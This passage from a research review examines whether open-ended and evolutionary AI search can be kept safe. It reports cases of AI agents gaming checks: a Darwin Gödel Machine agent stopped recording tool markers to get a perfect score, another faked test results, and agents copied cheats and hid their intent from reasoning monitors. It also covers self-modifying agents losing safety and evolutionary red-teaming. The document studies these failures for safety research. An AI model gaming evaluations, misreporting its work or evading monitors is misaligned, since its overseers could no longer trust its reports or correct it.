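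### A safety certificate that expires

Hughes and colleagues define an open-ended system as one whose outputs become increasingly hard to predict for an observer who stops learning. From this definition, Sheth and colleagues conclude that a safety test the system passes today may not cover what it produces later.

Let $h(A_{t'})$ be the harm that a future output $A_{t'}$ would cause, and let $M_t$ be what the observer has learned by time $t$. The risk, as the observer estimates it at time $t$, is

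$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t].$$

An output is acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. The certificate fails if an earlier output meets the threshold and a later one does not:

$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon < R_t(A_{t^*}) \quad \text{for some } t<t'<t^*.$$

Their example is a system that makes scientific discoveries, most of them harmless, until one makes a dangerous biological agent possible. As an illustration with invented numbers, say the harm is 1 for such a discovery and 0 for any other, so the risk is a probability, and the threshold is one in a million. An observer might put the risk of next month's discovery at one in ten million, which is below the threshold. The same observer has little idea what the system will be studying in five years, and might put the risk of a discovery then at one in a thousand, which is far above it. Certifying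 the system as safe for next month therefore doesn't show that it will be safe in year five.

Both risks in the formula are estimates made at time $t$, so it covers only cases where the observer already suspects the later output. It leaves out a more dangerous case, in which the observer rates the later output as safe and is wrong.

Certificates can clearly fail in this way, but the definition of open-endedness does not imply that they must, because outputs can be unpredictable even when the harm they can do is not. AlphaGo, which Hughes and colleagues count as open-ended, kept surprising experts but only ever placed stones on a board. A certificate can remain valid indefinitely if it limits what outputs can do, whatever they turn out to be. This works for digital organisms in a closed simulation, but not when the content itself is the hazard, as in Sheth and colleagues' example, because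 a sandbox can't help once people have read the recipe for a pathogen.

The mathematical argument is also weaker than it sounds. Novelty requires only that some later output be harder to predict, so prediction error could keep rising, from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, without ever reaching 2. Even if risk rose with unpredictability, it might never cross the threshold. Most searches so far have also reached a plateau, after which an old certificate should be more reliable.

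The definition also suggests a remedy. It requires outputs to become more predictable to an observer who keeps studying them, so such an observer can renew the certificate. Hughes and colleagues point out that if outputs became too complex for people to understand, the system would no longer be open-ended for human observers and might also be unsafe. Renewal therefore depends on whether people can continue to understand the outputs.

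AI systems sometimes change after they have been tested. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, an AI agent, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People reportedly noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later. OpenClaw is not an evolutionary search, but any test run before the first edit would have covered the agent only as it was without the new instructions.

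### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended AI faces a trilemma, in which improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily worsens the third. They offer no proof, but cite OpenClaw as evidence. It reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, and its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. A hasty release would explain this equally well.

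A weaker version, that nobody can maximise all three at once, is plausible because time used for checking can't be used for inventing, but the same is true of most engineering. The strong version would hold only if every system were already so well designed that improving one of the three would make another worse.

A robot experiment contradicts the strong version of this argument. In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022) had a simulated six-legged robot learn to walk in every direction without leaving a circle two metres in radius. A learned model predicted where each new gait would take the robot. The robot tried only gaits predicted to keep it inside the circle, and among those it preferred the ones least like any it had already learned. If it left the circle anyway, it used a familiar gait to return. The study compared this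 method with two that had no safety rule, giving each 10,000 trials per run and averaging over ten runs.

| Method | Times the robot had to be put back | Steps outside the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard quality-diversity | 54 | 908 |
| With predictions, no safety rule | 114 | 1,040 |
| With predictions and safety rule | 0 | 1 |

The safe version also found a slightly wider range of gaits than the other two in the same number of trials. Variety also helped with safety. When the researchers bred candidate gaits towards a specific target, the robot learned fewer gaits and strayed more often, perhaps because it had fewer kinds of gait to choose from. But the robot had advance information about where the danger was, which a designer of open-ended search may not have.

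The severity of the trade-off may depend on how people check each change. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares two kinds of gate for a system that modifies itself indefinitely. A classifier judges whether a change looks safe. Because some unsafe changes look like safe ones, it can keep the total risk finite only by becoming ever stricter. Under Scrivens's assumptions, the total number of useful changes it accepts is then also finite. A verifier proves that every change within a certain distance of a known safe system is safe. Across one million proposed changes, with the same limit on total risk, the classifier could accept at most about 87 useful ones and the verifier about 500,000.

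A follow-up, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), says that the proof covers only a specified domain. For large language models, the proof also relies on an estimate of how quickly behaviour changes as the weights change. Safety need not reduce novelty much if people can prove the property they care about, but nobody can yet write "enables no dangerous biology" as a property that can be proved.

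*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for a different trilemma: a society of AI agents can't keep evolving, stay completely isolated and remain as safe as it was all at once. In the paper's model, agents train only on their own outputs. If an important safe behaviour appears in one output in 1,000, and each training round uses 1,000 outputs, the chance that a round contains no example of it is $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. Such a round does nothing directly to preserve the behaviour.

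Under their central inequality, an isolated system cannot gain information about human standards. The information could stay constant, so the predicted decline depends on further assumptions about forgetting. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, treats the result as a design constraint rather than a universal law. Developers can avoid the constraint by ending the isolation, with outside checks and the option of returning to an earlier version.

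### Foxes, toads and bees

Animal breeding is the best evidence that people can steer evolution without fully understanding how it works. In 1959, researchers in Novosibirsk began breeding farm foxes for friendliness towards humans. *Human Social Evolution* reports that they chose about the tamest 10% of each generation as parents. The foxes became tame within 30 generations, which Ecoffet and colleagues cite as evidence that what an open-ended process produces can respond well to later shaping.

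Farmers had already bred the foxes' ancestors in captivity for about 50 years. According to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, the foxes' rapid response in the first ten generations strongly suggests that the necessary genetic variation was already present. The breeders also got floppy ears, curly tails and a longer mating season, none of which they had selected for.

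Other interventions went badly. In 1935, people released cane toads in Australia to control insects in sugarcane fields. The toads did not control the insects, and they have since spread over more than 1.2 million square kilometres. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* reports that populations of yellow-spotted monitor lizards, which die from eating the toxic toads, fell by more than 90% in some places.

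"Killer bees" are a more mixed case. They descend from African honeybees that researchers had brought to Brazil to increase honey production. Some colonies escaped in 1956 and interbred with local bees, and within 30 years their aggressive descendants had spread across the Americas. They reached Puerto Rico in 1994 and became gentle there in about 12 generations, but kept other traits, such as removing parasites. In *A soft selective sweep during rapid evolution of gentle behaviour*, Avalos, Pan and colleagues (2017) suggest that the bees became gentle because people destroyed the most aggressive colonies, few bees could leave or reach the remote island, and there were few predators to make aggression worthwhile. They know of nowhere else in the Americas where killer bees have become gentle.

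These cases differ mainly in who controlled reproduction. The fox breeders chose the parents in every generation, whereas nobody controlled which toads bred after their release. AlphaEvolve is like the fox farm because a program has no offspring unless the system selects it. An AI agent that could copy itself onto other people's computers would be more like the toads. The comparison with foxes is imperfect because an agent built on a language model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

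### What the designer still controls

The designer of an evolutionary search has several means of control. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) groups these by where people intervene: designers can restrict what the search may propose, change which proposals it keeps, or evolve attacks and defences against each other. If the search also keeps an archive that records each entry's parents, they can delete an entry that turns out to be dangerous, along with its descendants, and restart from an earlier ancestor.

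People can also read evolved code. When the Darwin Gödel Machine changes an agent's scaffold, an engineer can inspect the altered lines, whereas one step of gradient training may shift billions of weights by tiny amounts. But the scaffold still calls a language model whose weights are hard to interpret. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that if a search invented entirely new kinds of neural network, understanding them might take an inordinate amount of work. Sheth and colleagues add that small early differences can grow over a long run, which makes it hard to reproduce an outcome or trace its cause, even when every edit is recorded.

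A more radical reply is that perfect control may be the wrong aim. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life, including love, justice and creativity, came from people outgrowing the imperative to reproduce. They think it may be desirable for AI agents to outgrow the incentives of the search too. An agent completely devoted to a slightly wrong objective could be disastrous, and one that could question its objective might do better.

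The possibility that agents might outgrow their incentives and adopt better values is a reason to want less control, but it doesn't show that control is easy. If someone had run evolution as a breeding programme, they would have seen birth control as a serious failure. Agents that outgrew their incentives might also adopt worse values. Ecoffet and colleagues note that agents may be more likely to converge on good values if moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, which philosophers dispute.

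### Less controllable than what?

Reinforcement learning has both gaps Ecoffet and colleagues describe. A reward can fail to capture what its designer wanted, and a trained agent can pursue a goal that differs from the reward. Hughes and colleagues list these problems among the risks of open-ended agents, and much of the research they cite on them comes from reinforcement learning.

Sheth and colleagues reply that a fixed reward at least helps people predict what a trained agent will do, because the agent is more likely to do things that score highly. That is an advantage, but people can know that an agent will score highly without knowing how. The reward also matters less for control than what the agent can access. An open-ended search that invents obstacle courses inside a simulation is easier to contain than a conventionally trained agent with access to someone's bank account.

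When systems have equal abilities and equal access to the world, open-ended search still has a less direct incentive than search with a fixed goal, and it never yields a finished product that people can test once before releasing it. Agents that keep learning after release share the second problem, even if their goal is fixed. AlphaEvolve has neither problem when it works on a single scored task, because its objective is explicit and people can test the final program. The argument therefore applies to open-ended searches, whether or not they are evolutionary, and matters most when their outputs take effect outside a simulation.

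### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct safeguard is human selection, in which people choose the parents or veto candidates that look dangerous. Reviewing a million candidates at ten seconds each would take one person about 350 eight-hour days. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to do most of the choosing, and Sheth and colleagues suggest inexpensive automatic monitors that pass only doubtful cases to people. Cautious reviewers will also reject strange candidates, some of which would have been stepping stones to later discoveries. Even so, human selection isn't always a net loss for discovery. In early experiments, combining human choices with novelty search made the search more efficient.

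Constrained exploration keeps a search within a set distance of behaviour already known to be safe, so it rules out every discovery further away, including harmless ones. Lim and colleagues' robot lost almost nothing to its constraint because the boundary was accurate. A designer who is unsure which behaviour is dangerous has to draw a tighter boundary, which rules out more harmless discoveries.

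A complexity budget limits how complicated outputs may become, or how much each may differ from the last, so that reviewers can keep up. It slows the search and can also leave it stuck on a mediocre solution. With a budget of one change per step, the hiker's computer would never have improved on its second-rate bag unless it also kept an archive.

Repeated evaluation renews the safety certificate as the system changes. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) likewise concludes that if nobody can prove a safety property of a robot that learns after deployment, people must keep measuring it throughout the robot's life. Repeated evaluation excludes no ideas in advance, but it takes time. If a search pauses after every 1,000 rounds for tests that last as long as 250 rounds, it spends a fifth of its time waiting. A careful developer would need two kinds of test. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*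 recommends fixed tests, which make gradual decline visible, while Sheth and colleagues want tests that change with the system, because fixed ones can miss new kinds of harm.

Ecoffet and colleagues also propose a benchmark to measure how well a search can avoid forbidden results. The search is given two lists of niches, which are cells in a MAP-Elites archive. It has to find excellent solutions for every niche on one list without ever discovering a good solution for any niche on the other. A simpler version asks novelty search to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that hits a wall. Researchers could measure how much the restriction limits the search by counting the wanted niches that an unrestricted search fills and the restricted one doesn't. That number would be high if the routes to many wanted niches ran through forbidden ones.

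A search usually learns which niche a candidate belongs to by testing it, and even one test may be dangerous. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) points out that a perfect fitness function doesn't solve this, because an agent can do something catastrophic while it is still learning what to avoid. People often avoid such mistakes by imagining the consequences first, much as Lim and colleagues' robot did with its learned model. The benchmark can show whether a search can predict harm before testing a candidate, but only for dangers that someone has listed.

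## What experiments show about controlling evolved systems

Researchers often discover which results they should have forbidden only after a search has produced them. People who breed programs and simulated creatures have known this since the 1990s, and recent experiments on AI agents show similar failures. Hardly any of these experiments were designed to test whether evolved systems are harder to control than trained ones, but they show where control tends to fail and which safeguards help.

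### Meeting the letter of a fitness function

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose experiments surprised them. In many, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the experimenter wanted.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He hoped they would learn to walk or crawl, so he scored them on their average ground speed during ten simulated seconds. The creatures instead evolved tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before the scoring began.

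Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This sometimes produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as high as before, but they still weren't jumping. Each was a long pole with heavy blocks on top, and it scored by toppling head first so that its foot swung up into the air.

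GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. In one experiment, it had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave the whole population perfect scores. In a different system, digital organisms evolved to behave differently in an isolated test than in their normal world, so organisms that the researcher wanted to exclude passed the test.

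These are anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions because they make good stories, so we can't use them to estimate how often such things happen. But Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what people meant to select and what they selected. Researchers usually managed to fix the problem in the end. GenProg, for example, produced properly improved programs once the researchers had changed the fitness function or banned certain behaviour.

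These cases weaken one part of the argument that open-ended search is harder to control, the claim by Sheth and colleagues that a fixed reward at least helps people predict what an agent will do. Sims, Krcah and the GenProg researchers all wrote their own fixed scores and still did not foresee the results. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, known as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

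### A perfect score from a defeated check

The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents edit their own scaffolds, is a recent example. When its input was very long, the language model behind the agents sometimes wrote a tool command and its supposed result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, its output showed six tests as passed when none had run. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by the developers, such logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as having passed the tests.

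Zhang and colleagues had the system try to reduce these false reports. The scaffold recorded a special marker whenever a tool ran, so a marker in text the model had written itself meant that the model was imitating a tool call. Each new agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task, it earned up to 1 point for avoiding imitation and, if it succeeded, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the language model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

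Two agents stood out in a run of 150 rounds. One scored 1.67 by honest means. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported result if no tool had run. The other scored a perfect 2 after only two changes because it had stopped recording the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The check therefore found nothing, although the problem was still unsolved.

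A search that kept only the top scorer would have kept the cheat and discarded the real progress. The researchers could tell them apart because the archive stores each agent's parent and the exact edits made to it. They could read the edit that produced the perfect score and see that it had removed the lines recording the markers. Sakana AI says this record let the team catch the problem quickly.

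This is good evidence that a recorded lineage helps, but the case was easy. The agent was two edits from the start, and both were in readable code. A cheat that built up over hundreds of small edits would be much harder to spot, and the record helps only if someone decides to inspect it.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code that calculated it, but this agent defeated the check without seeing that code. The mistake was to let agents edit something the evaluator relied on, much as GenProg's programs could delete the answer files. Putting the markers where the agents couldn't edit them would have blocked this cheat.

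### Agents that become less safe as they change

An agent can also lose good behaviour that nobody is scoring. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that modify themselves as they gain experience. They looked at changes to an agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). The paper uses "evolve" loosely, because most of these agents had no population of competing variants.

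To study changes to the weights, the researchers tested models that had generated their own tasks and trained themselves on them. All the models became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually in two models that the researchers tested every 10 steps over 200 steps of training.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked on real programming problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with those strategies in its prompt. In the workflow experiment, a search program called AFlow spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to solve ordinary coding problems. It arrived at a workflow that looked harmless, in which the agent wrote three answers and then combined them. But the combining step sometimes favoured the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request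 could be the most harmful one.

The researchers also tried adding short warnings to the prompts, telling the first agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules and AFlow's combining step to pay attention to safety.

| What changed | Harmful coding requests | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
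| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The warnings helped but did not restore the original behaviour. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models did even less, raising its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%.

In a test of tool-building, eight models attempted 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could build a tool in the first task that could be dangerous to reuse carelessly in the second. On average, the models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This result shows a risk, but not that building tools made the models less safe, because there is no comparable figure for agents that built none.

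The drops in the table are too large to be noise, though each comes from a single agent. AFlow is the closest of these systems to an evolutionary search, since it altered workflows and used their scores to decide which to build on. The self-trained models are the furthest from one, because ordinary gradient-based training changed their weights. Safety fell in both, so the cause is probably not evolution itself. Both used a process that rewards task performance and doesn't take safety into account.

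### Tracing a failure to its cause

Comparing an agent before and after it changes can't show whether it would have failed the later tests anyway. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each self-modifying agent with a copy that cannot modify itself.

Both agents work as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including emails, calendars, health records and bank details. The self-modifying agent first does a series of ordinary tasks, during which it may rewrite its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The researchers then freeze it and give both agents new tasks that test, for example, whether an agent sends private information to someone who doesn't need it. Every task has a safe solution.

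Across three language models, the agents that had changed themselves completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for their unchanged counterparts. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while their counterparts failed none.

That zero is less impressive than it looks, because an automated search kept rewriting tasks to find ones that the changed agent failed and its partner passed. The final tests could therefore hardly have shown many failures by the partners. A fairer comparison includes every version of the tasks that the search tried. On those, the changed agents failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32%) and their partners 833 times (24%). Even this gap may be larger than in everyday use, because the search was designed to find the changed agents' weaknesses.

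Das and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each failure could be traced to something the agent had changed. In one of the clearer cases, an agent had written a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have done so by default. But the paired test can only show whether self-modification as a whole caused the failures, because the two agents differ in every change that one of them made.

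Showing that a particular change caused a behavior would require comparing two agents that differ only in that change. Lenski and colleagues ran this kind of test in Avida. They reversed the mutation that occurred just before the logic function EQU appeared, and the function disappeared. An archive that stores every edit would make the same test possible for AI agents.

A monitor offers some protection even when nobody knows what causes an agent's harmful outputs. Das and colleagues built one that reads the agent's written reasoning and checks it for risks the agent noticed but didn't address. On one of the three models, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when the agent had changed its tools. A flawed tool can do harm even when the agent's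 reasoning looks normal.

### Whether small losses add up

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey, warn that losses too small to notice could build up over many generations. If an agent loses 1% of its remaining safety in each generation, then after 50 generations it has

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

of what it started with, a loss of about 40%. This is arithmetic, not a measurement. It assumes that every generation loses the same share and that nothing ever restores the loss.

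Real agents don't always decline so smoothly. The self-trained models that Shao and colleagues followed did get steadily worse, but a customer-service agent in the same study behaved well for 50 rounds and then collapsed after a single event. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with high ratings and started offering them when it shouldn't.

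The arithmetic still helps a developer decide what to compare an agent with. Suppose a developer accepts any new version that is at most 5% less safe than its parent. An agent that steadily loses 1% per generation will always pass. If the developer compares each version with the original agent instead, the sixth generation will fail, with 94.1% of the original safety remaining. The test needs enough tasks to measure such a small difference reliably. Either comparison would catch a sudden collapse like the refund agent's early, provided the developer tests often enough.

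### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Bad behaviour can also spread through a population without selection. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test. An agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. It could also submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

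When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This is imitation, not evolution, because the agents only read one another's work. The models' weights never changed, no agent had offspring, and no rule removed the honest agents.

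Rejecting cheats did not stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. When the record did not label the cheat, a message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

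The effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Those figures come from GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' code, the share of cheats on one problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

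In an evolutionary search, a trick that exploits a flaw in the evaluator could spread through both selection and imitation. If one of the earlier programs in AlphaEvolve's prompt uses such a trick, selection will keep that program, and the language model may copy the trick into unrelated lineages. Deleting the program and its descendants would then not be enough. The archive would also have to record which programs the model read before writing each new one, so that people could check the other lineages that may have copied the trick. Vaid did not test an evolutionary search, so how often this happens is unknown.

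What passes from one agent to the next also matters. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. That is close to the 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat, so starting each generation with a short summary instead of a full history may remove much of the effect.

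### Using evolution to look for failures

A method that is good at finding loopholes can also help people close them. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapts MAP-Elites to find prompts that make a language model misbehave. Each cell of the archive represents one combination of risk type and prompt style. One language model alters prompts found so far, and another judges whether each new prompt draws a worse response than the one already in its cell.

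The archive gives developers examples of many different weaknesses to use in training, whereas a search for the single most effective prompt might return a hundred versions of the same weakness. Samvelyan and colleagues found that a model trained on such examples became more resistant to further attacks of this kind. *Ruby Teaming*, one later version of the method, gives the search a memory of its earlier attempts.

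The method has the usual limits of quality-diversity search. It looks only for the kinds of failure that somebody has listed, and an empty cell may mean either that the model is safe there or that the search missed a failure. Like any evaluator, the judge can be wrong, so the search may find prompts whose harmless outputs the judge marks as harmful. Attackers can use the same method, but developers can run it first, before they release a model.

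### Evolved and trained systems compared

None of this shows that evolved systems are harder to control than trained ones, because gradient training can produce equally unwelcome surprises. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which agents cheated on coding tasks. A monitor could detect the cheating by reading the agents' written reasoning. But when the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

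The Darwin Gödel Machine's cheat was easier to expose because its developers could read the code edit that caused it. This advantage comes from changing readable code, not from using evolution. Evolution strategies change a model's weights, and the resulting weights are no easier to read than those produced by gradient training.

One experiment suggests that evolution can produce networks that are easier to understand. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small neural networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents. The researchers trained the others with gradients to draw the same pictures.

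The pictures matched closely, but the networks that produced them were organised very differently. In the evolved network that drew a skull, changing one connection could open or close the mouth without changing the rest of the face. Similar changes to the trained copy distorted the picture in ways that matched no recognisable feature. If large AI systems differed in the same way, people could find and adjust the part responsible for a behaviour more easily in an evolved system than in a trained one.

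That is a broad conclusion to draw from a few tiny networks, and the comparison changed several things at once. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target and chose every parent by eye, and the networks started small and grew. The trained copies had a fixed target from the start. The cleaner structure may therefore come from the route the search took, not from using mutation instead of gradients. Evolution strategies that optimise a fixed score might produce networks just as tangled as the trained ones.

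Kumar and colleagues compared networks with the same output, but there seems to be no study that compares how controllable evolved and gradient-trained AI systems are when their capabilities are equal. Abdi and colleagues trained the same language models with evolution strategies and with reinforcement learning, but the side effect they measured was loss of earlier abilities, not loss of safety.

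Researchers could extend this set-up to answer the question. They would train copies of one model by each method until the copies reached the same score on the same task, then check how often each copy refused harmful requests, exploited flaws in a grader or behaved differently when it seemed to be unobserved. They would need several runs of each method, because evolved agents can differ a lot from one another. A similar experiment could compare evolved scaffolds with scaffolds written by engineers, again at equal scores.
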